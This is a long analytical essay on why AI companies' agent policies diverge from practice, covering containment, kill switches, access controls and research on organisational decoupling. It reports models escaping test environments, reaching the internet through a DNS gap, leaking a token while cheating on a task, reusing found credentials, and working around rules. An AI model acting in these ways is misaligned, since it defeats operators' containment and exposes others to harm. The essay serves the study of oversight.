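In July, during an evaluation, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains part of what had been missing from the company's monitoring. This had covered what OpenAI considered its riskiest work, including frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models, but not every run in which a model could use tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every word or fragment it generates and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much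 computing power as the work it monitors. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

An incident a month later tested that rule. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

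The monitor detected the problem, but staff had no working way to stop the model promptly. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they exceeded it by about two hours. It would be premature to call this decoupling, because OpenAI stopped the affected work and said it would resume only after checking its repairs. It also said it would retrain that model from the start. Still, the model kept running even though OpenAI had a policy, a monitor and a person on duty, which shows why a written stopping rule needs drills.

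OpenAI's later changes went beyond fixing the switch. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes training and evaluation in what the company calls "an offline world". OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries by looking for ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. They found weaknesses of all three kinds, which suggests that taking a training system offline is a long engineering job and that the word "offline" in a policy document could mean very little.

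In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting system. Frontier models train without live internet access, and the strongest models keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

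Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it measures only the last step. With September's times for the alert and its acknowledgement, a model could still have run for almost 19 minutes:

15 minutes + 3 minutes + 35 seconds = 18 minutes 35 seconds

The thieves at Binance emptied five wallets in four minutes. An automatic stop removes the three-minute wait for a person, so detection becomes the slow part. That is a good reason to value the offline environment above the fast switch, since an agent with no route out can do less damage before anyone notices.

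Stopping a model also doesn't cancel its credentials. TechSpot reports that another internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. Switching off that model would have left the token working for anyone who found it. OpenAI's agents also found other developers' keys online and used them to get data from the US Census Bureau. Fisher and Galluzzo warned about this danger of agents finding forgotten credentials.

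### Who can check the repairs

OpenAI publishes reports on its incidents, but outsiders have also found or reported some. Transluce, an AI research group, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when TechSpot wrote about it, and the department found no sign of damage. In Australia, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September.

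There doesn't seem to be an independent test of the 35-second halt. The US government reviews frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily and the details of the process weren't public in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so it's hard to know whether the reviewers examine training environments.

Government testers can be useful when a lab gives them access. In an earlier collaboration, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some flaws in its products, changed how it enforced some policies and retrained some of its classifiers. An outside tester could test containment in the same way, by ordering a halt at an unannounced time, measuring how long the model keeps running, and then checking whether its credentials still work.

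OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written them. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. As in auditing, a company could get very good at writing the documents, and a reviewer who sees only those may not notice that a shutdown switch has never been tested.

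### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, but it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

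Microsoft's policy is ahead of its practice, but this isn't decoupling yet, because Microsoft openly called the code a draft and gave a date for using it. It will be decoupling if Microsoft's models still work around rules well after 2027 while the company continues to cite the code.

The code's rule about failing a task addresses the behaviour in Anthropic's October report, where Claude mostly worked around obstacles when it should have stopped. Anthropic had already been training its models to behave better, but found the training insufficient for web search and computer use. Microsoft will probably face the same difficulty. A rule about a model's behaviour limits its authority only when something outside the model enforces it, and OpenAI's September failure shows that this enforcement can also fail.

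### Weaker promises and stricter practice

Critics can point to four leading labs that weakened their pause pledges. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases and training, but that neither is stopping. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and each lab decided for itself when to resume. A pause pledge would matter most if making a model safe took a year while rivals caught up, and nothing in 2026 tested whether a lab would accept such a delay.

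The labs' conduct still appears to be more than a show. Organizations that mainly want approval would probably choose measures that require little sacrifice, but OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and accepted a large bill for monitoring, and Anthropic took engineers off products that earn money. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. The only three agents in the AI Agent Index with documented third-party tests also came from these two companies.

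However, the labs made most of these changes after something had gone wrong and under heavy outside pressure. The Hugging Face incident led to a Senate investigation. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), American lawmakers also stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its environment. Meta and Anthropic had therefore both wrongly trusted outside testers to keep a model contained. Because this weakness appeared at two competitors in one summer, it is probably common in the industry, and other labs that use outside testers may have it without knowing.

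One lab's disclosure seems to have led another to improve. Anthropic began its July investigation because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face escape, and the investigation uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have continued to rely on a single layer of protection.

This also makes comparisons between labs difficult. OpenAI had the best score in the White House study and Anthropic had the best grade in the 2026 index, yet these two companies account for most of the incidents described here. Good documentation didn't prevent those incidents, but a lab that doesn't search its records for incidents, or doesn't publish what it finds, will look safer than it is. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a lack of reported incidents there would be weak evidence that the company is safe.

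The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the July escape and most of the pauses and new containment measures. Its reviewers mostly judged what the labs had written, and they were largely right about that, since the pledges had become weaker. The stronger evidence about how labs manage their agents came later, when failures forced the labs to describe which limits had existed and which had not worked.

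## Deliberate show, internal conflict or delay: explaining the gap

Nobody outside the retailer can tell why its engineers never replaced the assistant's password. The managers may have wanted only a policy to show customers, the security and sales teams may each think the other is responsible, or the work may be planned for next spring. The database permissions look the same in every case. The frontier labs' motives are similarly unclear. They made most of their 2026 repairs just after learning of a failure and while under heavy public pressure, and either the discovery or the pressure could have prompted them to act.

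The reason for the gap matters because the remedies differ. An inspector can catch a company that is pretending to reduce risk, but won't do much for one whose departments disagree about who should act.

### Seventeen companies with similar policies

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations that were under pressure to behave responsibly towards society and the environment. All 17 had adopted the expected policies, such as ethical codes. They matched the firms by industry and size in groups of two or three, each with one firm that consistently carried out its policies and at least one that didn't. They conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and unions.

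They scored each firm on four conditions: how easily firms in its industry could hide what they did, whether outsiders agreed about what such firms owed society, whether the firm's own managers agreed, and whether those managers saw social responsibility more as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risks and costs. To score the first condition, they compared outsiders' ratings of firms with those of a rating agency that had better data. Outsiders rated banks and food companies much too generously but judged chemical companies more accurately, because data on emissions are public.

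Two combinations of conditions were associated with decoupling. In one, which Crilly and colleagues call evasive decoupling, firms could easily hide their practices, and their managers disagreed about the firm's responsibilities and thought mainly about risk. In all three firms that fit this pattern, the social responsibility unit belonged to communications or corporate relations. An executive at one of them, a food company, admitted that the company had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its internal behaviour.

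In emergent decoupling, outsiders disagreed about what the firm should do, and so did its managers. Regions or business units interpreted the policy for themselves and reached different answers. This could happen even where outsiders could see a firm's practices fairly well. One campaigner who had visited a technology company's factories in China thought that even its headquarters staff didn't know enough about conditions there.

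Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a firm's fit with a combination of conditions was its lowest score on any of them. One energy company scored 0.66 for ease of hiding, 0.67 for thinking mainly about risk and 1 for disagreement among managers, so its fit with evasive decoupling was 0.66. By this measure, evasive decoupling accounts for 31% of the decoupling in the sample and emergent decoupling for 27%. The other 42% fits neither. Some of it comes from a company in the extractive industries whose managers agreed on doing little.

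Firms also didn't always fake compliance when they could hide it. Another food company could have done so as easily as the one with the awards, but it carried out its policies because its managers wanted the trust of suppliers and communities, who had good reason to doubt any food company's promises. When outsiders can't easily see what a company does, proof can become valuable. An AI vendor whose competitors all show the same certificate might win customers by letting them test its agent's permissions.

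A bank in the sample shows how easily delay can be mistaken for decoupling. It adopted its policy in 2004, much later than the others, and its record was mediocre when the researchers did their interviews a year or two after that. Later ratings suggested that it was catching up.

This is one firm, and the study covers only 17, mostly at a single point in time. The researchers had to infer intent from what executives told them and what critics alleged. They write that experiments and data collected over time would be needed to establish whether the patterns are causal. Still, their study is the best evidence we have that firms under the same pressure can have the same gap for different reasons.

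### Inside companies that build and use AI

No study of AI policies seems to have used the same matched design. The closest evidence comes from interviews with the people who are supposed to make the policies work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements.

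The ethics workers said that their colleagues were mostly friendly and wanted to help, but the ethics workers lacked the authority to require a change before a product launched. A former engineer told the researchers that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. The ethics workers therefore relied on persuasion. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Whether anyone fixed a problem depended a lot on who happened to be on the team.

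The ethics workers thought product managers held the power, since they set a software product's priorities and schedule. But *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) found that some product managers, usually at larger companies, assumed another team had already made sure the AI was safe to use. One said he was trusting that his colleagues had approved it. The study drew on interviews with 25 product managers, mostly in the technology industry, and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries.

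Together, the two studies describe a launch that nobody really checks, without either the ethics worker or the product manager having to deceive anyone. The ethics worker sees the risk but can't stop the launch, while the product manager could delay it but believes someone else has approved it. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) likewise lists inconsistent accountability among the problems of overseeing AI risk, which seems similar to what Crilly and colleagues describe in regional units.

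Rewards have the same effect. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions were closely tied to shipping products. At a company that depended on user engagement, an intern had to find evidence that a harmful feature would cost more money than fixing it. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company carried on by default. His team also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganizations like this break up the personal relationships that ethics workers rely on when they have no formal power.

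Rules may also come without guidance on how to apply them to the work. Engineers given a toolkit for measuring fairness asked Ali and colleagues' interviewees what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% of respondents said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge. That figure needs some caution, because 27% ticked "none" in the same list, so at least 4% must have ticked both.

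*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) applies the NIST framework to different roles and AI systems in consumer lending. In a related argument, it treats the gap as a problem of translation, because a framework may depend on conditions it can't create. For example, NIST can advise the retailer to document what its assistant is for, but it can't give the retailer's engineer permission to miss a deadline.

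*Striving for Responsible AI* (Thuis and Levina, 2025) follows a European telecommunications company through three years of trying to connect its AI policy to practice. The company appointed governance officers, set up an ethics council and made an AI development platform a central part of its controls. Staff often ignored the platform and did their governance work in simpler tools of their own, so an auditor who looked only at the platform could have wrongly concluded that they weren't doing this work. Workshops, regular meetings to review models, and standards that staff applied to themselves helped bring practice closer to policy.

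Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that policy-practice and means-ends decoupling can both explain why companies implement responsible AI poorly. In the review, some practitioners push for change while others protect the way things already work.

Middle-level staff would probably describe muddling through, as they do here, whether or not executives wanted only a show. An executive who did could hire a sincere ethics team, give it no authority and keep paying bonuses for launches. The team would then report the same obstacles that Ali and colleagues heard about. The researchers themselves suggest that the lack of authority may reflect the "intended symbolic nature of the role". The executives who decided on the team's powers could settle the question, but these studies mostly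 didn't interview them.

### An objection to "principle versus practice"

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people work out what a principle means while dealing with particular data, users and technical problems. They reject the usual assumption that an organization starts with a clear principle and then applies it well or badly. In their view, there may be no fixed principle from which practice could depart.

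In one study, researchers interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field cares about its purpose, so differences in practice are unlikely to come from a lack of commitment. Two interviewees understood privacy in almost opposite ways. One had helped design a chatbot for people who might be under an abuser's control. It had no accounts, didn't collect users' internet addresses, reset after two hours of inactivity and had a button for leaving quickly. The other, an investigator, thought privacy meant guarding the data he already held, and was willing to exploit any data that might reveal a victim. Because "respects privacy" can mean such different things, an outsider with that item on a checklist could pass both of them or fail either one.

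This is a good objection to many claims about decoupling, particularly where a policy promises fairness or human oversight without defining it. A researcher should find out what the organization thought it was promising before calling something a gap. But the study relies on what people said about their work, and some of its own cases look like ordinary gaps. One developer, for example, wanted to work closely with the people who would use a risk-assessment tool, but had no resources or mandate to do so.

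The objection is much weaker for an agent's permissions. When a company requires each agent to have its own identity and then lets some agents run without one, there is little room to interpret the rule differently. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's argument is therefore another reason to test explanations on cases about access before cases that call for judgment.

### Whether "ethics washing" assumes what it should prove

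Critics of AI companies often call the gap ethics washing without examining the motive behind it. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) thought ethics washing was real and growing, but also warned of "ethics bashing", in which critics become so suspicious that they dismiss ethics and moral philosophy altogether.

Several definitions of washing include deceit. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) defines the practice as using ethics for misleading communication. A related term, AI-washing, covers companies that exaggerate or hide their use of AI. The definition in *AI-washing* (2025) requires an intention to promote products or avoid scrutiny. These definitions are reasonable, but anyone who uses them has to find evidence of deceit or intention.

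In practice, the gap is often the only evidence. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) places ethics washing among deceptive corporate practices and gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits. An outsider could confirm these facts about a company without learning its intent. The company might have written the pledge to mislead regulators, or it might be a start-up that wrote the pledge sincerely last month.

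Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by using the gap itself to distinguish ethics washing from real ethical action. But that makes "ethics washing" another name for the gap, so it can't explain why the gap exists. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) has a more useful version, in which ethics serves a company's reputation without binding its decisions. A researcher can check this by looking for a decision that the ethics policy changed, such as a launch the company delayed to its own disadvantage.

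Intent can sometimes be proved, but it takes evidence beyond the gap itself. Executives sometimes admit it, as the food company's executive nearly did, and courts can demand internal emails. Some New York employers reportedly paid for a bias audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit, which probably wasn't an accident.

Good faith is also a weak defence. Berjon points out that people who meant well have caused much of the world's misery. If the assistant deletes a customer's records, the retailer's sincerity doesn't reduce the harm. Intent matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, but a regulator can require the retailer to replace the password without first deciding whether anyone meant to mislead.

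*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a separate term, "ethics suppression", for cases without deceit. In these cases, a company keeps its review bodies, but competition shortens schedules and moves decisions elsewhere until the reviewers have little influence. This mechanism closely matches what the ethics workers described, but Frimpong's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft relies on public documents, which seldom show who overruled whom or why.

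### Four explanations and their predictions

Four explanations for the gap come up repeatedly, and any of them could apply to the retailer. It may have sought legitimacy and stopped once it had the policy its customer wanted. It may intend to replace the password when better tools for managing agents are available. It may find replacing the password too much trouble because other programs could break. Or its managers may not know that the assistant can delete records.

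Most evidence of a gap fits all four, so each explanation needs a prediction that the other three don't make.

| Explanation | Its distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy seeking | Of two controls that cost the same, organizations neglect the one outsiders can't see | Supported in part outside AI, untested for agents |
| Delay | The gap shrinks as a measure gets older, with no change in pressure, cost or knowledge | Contradicted for basic access controls, untested for open-ended agents |
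| Cost and friction | The gap closes once a control is cheap and easy, even if no outsider can see it | Supported, but weakly |
| Ignorance | The gap closes once managers learn what an agent can do, even if nothing else changes | Untested, and contradicted as a complete explanation |

**Legitimacy.** The evasive firms in Crilly and colleagues' study were all in industries where outsiders were easy to mislead, as the theory predicts. Much of the evidence on AI also fits the theory. Thomson Reuters reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing information about AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, while execution lagged. Most products in the AI Agent Index had a documented compliance standard, but few had published safety results.

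Visible measures usually also take less work. Publishing a policy is easier than rebuilding an agent's permissions, so a company that cared only about saving effort would produce the same pattern as one putting on a show. A fair test would compare two controls that require similar effort but differ in visibility, and none of the studies or surveys did this.

Some evidence also suggests that safety measures aren't purely ceremonial. Two-thirds of the organizations in the EMA survey said that an internal review had delayed or stopped an agent, which customers would rarely hear about. Smith and colleagues found that respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, a kind of red-team test. The difference in probability is smaller. If 3% of respondents without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 30%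 of those with one did. The same respondents reported both the policy and the testing, and careful companies may do more of each. Still, an association this strong would be unlikely if AI policies were usually empty.

Delay is a weak explanation where the tools have existed for years. Companies have long had standards for identities and access rights, and they can already issue credentials that expire. Yet more than a third of the organizations in the EMA survey that required a separate identity for every agent didn't consistently enforce the rule. Missing technology doesn't explain a password that never expires, though a company may still need time to apply a familiar control to a new kind of software, as the late-adopting bank did with its social policies.

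Trends over time would be more informative, but the available surveys don't follow the same companies. In a 2022 survey with MIT Sloan Management Review, BCG found that 52% of organizations had a responsible-AI programme but that 79% of those programmes were limited in scale and scope, which leaves about 11% of organizations with a full programme (52% × 21%). In 2026 BCG reported that nearly half of companies hadn't yet adopted the more substantive elements of responsible AI, which implies that slightly more than half had. The difference could reflect a large improvement over four years, or it could arise because the two surveys asked about different things.

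Research on large companies doesn't show whether delay or cost explains the gap. Bughin (2023), in *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice*, examined 1,500 of the world's largest listed companies and found that those with more uses for AI and more spending on it had implemented more of the practices for trustworthy AI. These companies may have had more time to learn, or more money.

The survey of product workers has the most relevant evidence on whether effort explains the gap. The most common responsible practice was protecting data privacy, at 47%, and the least common was adversarial testing, at 14%. Clear incentives from the employer had a statistically significant association with audits and adversarial testing, which take a team, but not with privacy precautions or documenting models and data, which one person can do without much help. People seem to need rewards mainly for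 the practices that take more effort.

Cost doesn't easily explain responsible-AI training, which Smith and colleagues class as expensive but which came second, at 43%. Training produces a completion record that a company can show to a customer or regulator, so legitimacy may be the better explanation. Companies also often leave a retired agent's credentials working, although cancelling a credential takes minutes. Most of the effort may go into finding the credential or checking what else uses it.

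If Frimpong is right, competition should make friction worse, but *Doing versus saying*, the journal article on Bughin's research, found something closer to the opposite. Competitive pressure was associated with implementing responsible-AI measures, while social pressure was associated with designing them but not with implementing them. Both may be true, because a bank competing for cautious customers and a lab racing to release a model face different kinds of competition.

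**Ignorance.** Many managers don't know what their agents can do. Nearly half of the organizations in the EMA survey had no reliable list of their agents, and IBM's testers found developers who hadn't realized what their permitted commands allowed. BCG's *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* describes a survey in which 55% of organizations overestimated their progress on responsible AI, though BCG sells advice on the subject.

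But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, even if it explains why some managers are so confident. A company that tells a pollster it isn't enforcing its own rule evidently knows about the gap. So do the many respondents who agreed that they had deployed AI before setting up the right safeguards. EY (2025) found, from firms' own reports, that most had responsible-AI principles but on average had strong controls in only three of nine areas.

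The four explanations can also apply to different stages of the same case, and probably usually do. Legitimacy explains quite well why companies adopt a policy and a filter first. Once the customer is satisfied, the permissions go unfixed without anyone deciding to neglect them, because fixing them is tedious, might break something and is no one's particular job. Deliberate deception seems to account for a minority of cases among ordinary companies that use agents, but the evidence for this is mostly what insiders say about themselves.

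Another possible explanation is that outside pressure weakens companies' control over their AI systems. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that new rules lead companies to add legal, compliance and ethics bodies until nobody has clear authority over an AI system. The paper is purely theoretical, but researchers could test the idea by comparing how long heavily and lightly regulated companies take to halt an agent in an unannounced drill.

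### What evidence would decide

The most useful data would be measured permissions from the same few hundred companies every six months. Researchers could then see whether gaps close with age and what changes just before they close.

The EU's AI Act will provide a rough natural experiment, because its rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, but only in August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. As an invented example, if unused permissions fell from 60% to 40% of the total in the first group by the summer of 2028, and from 60% to 50% in the second, the estimated effect of the rules would be the extra 10 percentage points, since the second group shows roughly what would have happened anyway. If delay alone explained the gap, the two groups would not differ. The comparison would be imprecise because hiring software and machine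 parts differ in many ways and some companies will prepare early. It also couldn't show whether companies acted to look proper or to avoid a fine.

A change in a widely used product would test more cleanly whether effort is the main obstacle. If a cloud provider made narrow, short-lived credentials the default, limiting an agent would suddenly take less effort for all its customers, while outsiders could see no more than before. If effort is the main obstacle, most of the gap should close within months. If customers switch back to broad access, something else is keeping the gap open.

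An experiment could test all four explanations together. Where the Gujarat study of pollution auditors changed several things at once, a cloud provider could test each change separately by randomly dividing willing customers into four groups:

- The first group gets nothing. If delay is the explanation, these companies will limit their agents' access about as often as the others.
- The second gets a list of everything its agents can reach, which tests ignorance.
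- The third gets a button that removes unused permissions and can restore them at once, which tests cost.
- The fourth learns that its own customers will see, in six months, how much unused access its agents have. This tests legitimacy.

The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose 30% of the first group would limit their agents' access within six months, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50% in another group. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

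(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90 companies

or 360 in all, and somewhat more to allow for making three comparisons. The provider could measure the result from its own records without asking anyone how confident they feel.

The comparison would be imperfect. Managers given a button for removing unused permissions would also learn from it that they have some, and companies that volunteer are probably more careful than those that don't. Managers may also need both to know about the problem and to have an easy way to fix it. If the list and the button each have little effect alone, a fifth group that gets both would test this.

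## How a formal measure comes to reduce risk

Researchers have studied a few organizations where a formal measure came to govern practice or produce its intended result, a process called recoupling. The best-known case began with a policy that managers had adopted only for show.

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a formal, analytical method for dividing up its budget. Its leaders disliked the method and went on dividing the money informally. To make the method look real, they hired people who knew how to do the analysis, and these people believed in it. As their numbers and influence grew, they led the agency to use the method for its actual decisions.

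Something similar could happen at the retailer. If it hires a security engineer to answer customers' questionnaires, the engineer will probably discover what the assistant's password gives access to and may want to fix it. But Tilcsik studied only one agency, and its new staff needed power as well as conviction. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were also committed, but they couldn't stop a launch.

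Taking a policy seriously can also do harm. Ramoglou and colleagues described a development charity whose staff made the count of beneficiaries their goal, although that count is a poor guide to whether anyone's health has improved. The charity closed its policy-practice gap but ended up with a means-ends gap. A budgeting method, by contrast, does its job once people budget with it.

### Finding out whether a measure works

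*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) examines what keeps the means-ends gap small. It compares two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. For 13 social and environmental programmes the companies had carried out, it assesses whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought each had achieved its purpose. In three cases the managers were satisfied and the beneficiaries weren't, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries.

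One of the mining companies and the water utility succeeded in five of their seven programmes. The other two companies succeeded in one of six. Managers at all four named regulation as the main outside pressure, so pressure doesn't easily explain the difference. The two more successful companies let local managers find out what was happening at their own sites and change the programmes accordingly. The other two collected information centrally and tried to do the same thing everywhere.

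The successful mining company, for example, consulted local people about its HIV programme. Within three years, about 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered, and nearly half of those had started treatment. (The researchers altered such figures slightly to keep the companies anonymous.) But the same company set up a whistle-blowing programme for mine safety without producing such local knowledge. Its managers thought this programme worked, but the evidence from the workers' side was negative.

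For 11 of the programmes, the researchers could tell whether the people running them had produced local knowledge. All five that had produced it succeeded, and the other six failed. Such a perfect match is suspicious because the same researchers judged both the knowledge and the outcomes. They also built their explanation from these cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones. And they relied on people's perceptions of success rather than measuring results directly.

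Managers' reasons differed too. At the two more successful companies, 12 of 45 interviewees volunteered that social responsibility raises profits. At the other two, none of the 36 interviewees did, and 17 described social responsibility as a way to reduce risks. Crilly and colleagues had similarly found that evasive firms thought mainly about risk.

The study suggests that the people who run an AI agent should be able to change the measures that depend on judgment. The retailer's help-desk team could record which of the filter's alerts were useful and what the filter missed, then adjust it. A central rule that every team must review 50 transcripts a week would be easier to audit but might achieve nothing. Permissions need less local adjustment, though someone who knows the job still has to decide what access it requires.

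### Seven controls

An AI agent policy governs practice most reliably when the company's systems block actions that violate it. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies covers seven controls that can do this, spanning the agent's whole life cycle.

An **inventory** usually starts as a spreadsheet, which can't stop unlisted agents from running. The agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the inventory. This slows down small experiments, and if registration takes weeks, people will run agents under their own logins. An inventory becomes a formality when managers fill it in once a year from memory. To prevent that, the company has to compare it regularly with the agents that are running.

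The login system gives each agent a **separate identity** by issuing it its own key, which the system can tie to that agent. Each identity then needs an owner and regular renewal. But a company can give 60 agents separate identities and still make them all administrators. An attacker who steals one of their keys will also leave logs that look like the agent's normal work.

The database, operating system or network enforces an **allow-list**. The main difficulty is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing its coding agent as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Tired staff may add an entry that permits everything, and their company can still tell an auditor that the agent has an allow-list. A list can also become too permissive as the agent's job changes.

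**Authorization at the moment of action** deals with outdated permissions, like the help-desk agent's permission to reset passwords. A central service checks every request against current rules. Someone has to write those rules, each check delays the action, and the agents stop if the service breaks down. To avoid the delay, engineers may store the service's decisions and reuse them. The agencies describe how an attacker who takes over a component connected to a customer-support agent could then use the stored decisions to reach sensitive account functions.

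The check can also become a formality if the service refers difficult cases to a person. Fisher and Galluzzo warned about people who click "allow" without reading, but had no measurements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* now reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. The blog Hyrax reports a more revealing test, in which human testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and caught 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands (89%).

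Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent work for longer without interruption, so an independent replication would be valuable. A classifier that misses 116 dangerous commands also can't replace a limit on access. But the result suggests that constant human approval is much weaker than many policies assume. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes, which suggests that people pay attention when they have fewer, more meaningful decisions to make. The six agencies would keep human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and would have the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are.

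**Full records** need a log that the agent can't alter. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, calls for records of the prompts that agents create and of inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. Storage costs money, and the logs may contain customer data that also needs protection. They also get long and repetitive, so a company can easily keep them all without reading them. A manager can check for this by picking one action from last month and asking the team to name who authorized it.

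An **automatic stop** can cut an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. False alarms interrupt useful work, which tempts staff to make the trigger less sensitive until it almost never fires. The stop may also fail when someone needs it, as OpenAI's did in September, so it requires regular drills.

**Withdrawal of access at retirement** works best with credentials that expire, because then nobody has to remember to cancel them. However, a useful agent may stop at a bad moment if nobody renews its credential. Automatic renewal avoids this, but if it continues whether or not anyone still uses the agent, the company in effect has a permanent password again. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires government agencies to shut down the agent's processes and remove or repurpose its data, tools and logs. A company should archive the logs first, since it may discover a retired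 agent's mistakes months later.

### How many agents the policy really covers

A company can measure its policy-practice gap by counting how many agents have each control. Suppose a firm's AI policy covers 60 agents. Each row of the table counts only agents that were also counted in every row above it.

| Stage | Agents | Share of all 60 | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the policy | 60 | 100% | |
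| In the inventory | 48 | 80% | 80% |
| Has its own identity | 30 | 50% | 63% |
| Has an allow-list | 20 | 33% | 67% |
| Allow-list enforced from outside the agent | 12 | 20% | 60% |
| Also passes a stop drill | 9 | 15% | 75% |

The firm could truthfully report that its policy covers every agent, that 80% are in the inventory, or that 75% of those it drilled stopped properly. But its real coverage is 9 of 60, or 15%. No single step looks disastrous, since each keeps between 60% and 80% of the agents, but the losses multiply:

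0.8 × 0.625 × 0.667 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.15

Even 15% may overstate coverage, because the count leaves out records, retirement and authorization at the moment of action. It also weights all agents equally. If the nine covered agents only summarize meetings while the other 51 include everything that can move money, the firm has protected the wrong ones. The firm should publish a separate figure for agents that can delete records, make payments or change live systems.

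The table also helps the firm decide what to do next. Adding the 12 missing agents to the inventory would bring that row to 100%, but it wouldn't raise real coverage until those agents also had the other controls. Enforcing the eight allow-lists that exist only on paper would help more. If 75% of those agents also passed the drill, coverage would rise to 15 of 60, or 25%.

The firm also has to find out that it has 60 agents when its inventory lists only 48. It can estimate the total by making a second list from login records and bills for model use. If 32 of the 40 agents on that list are also in the inventory, the inventory covers 80% of the list. If it covers the same share of all the firm's agents, the total is 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60. The two lists together contain 56 agents, so about four are on neither. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the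 other. An agent that someone runs under a personal login may be missing from both, so the true number is probably higher.

### Whether fewer things go wrong

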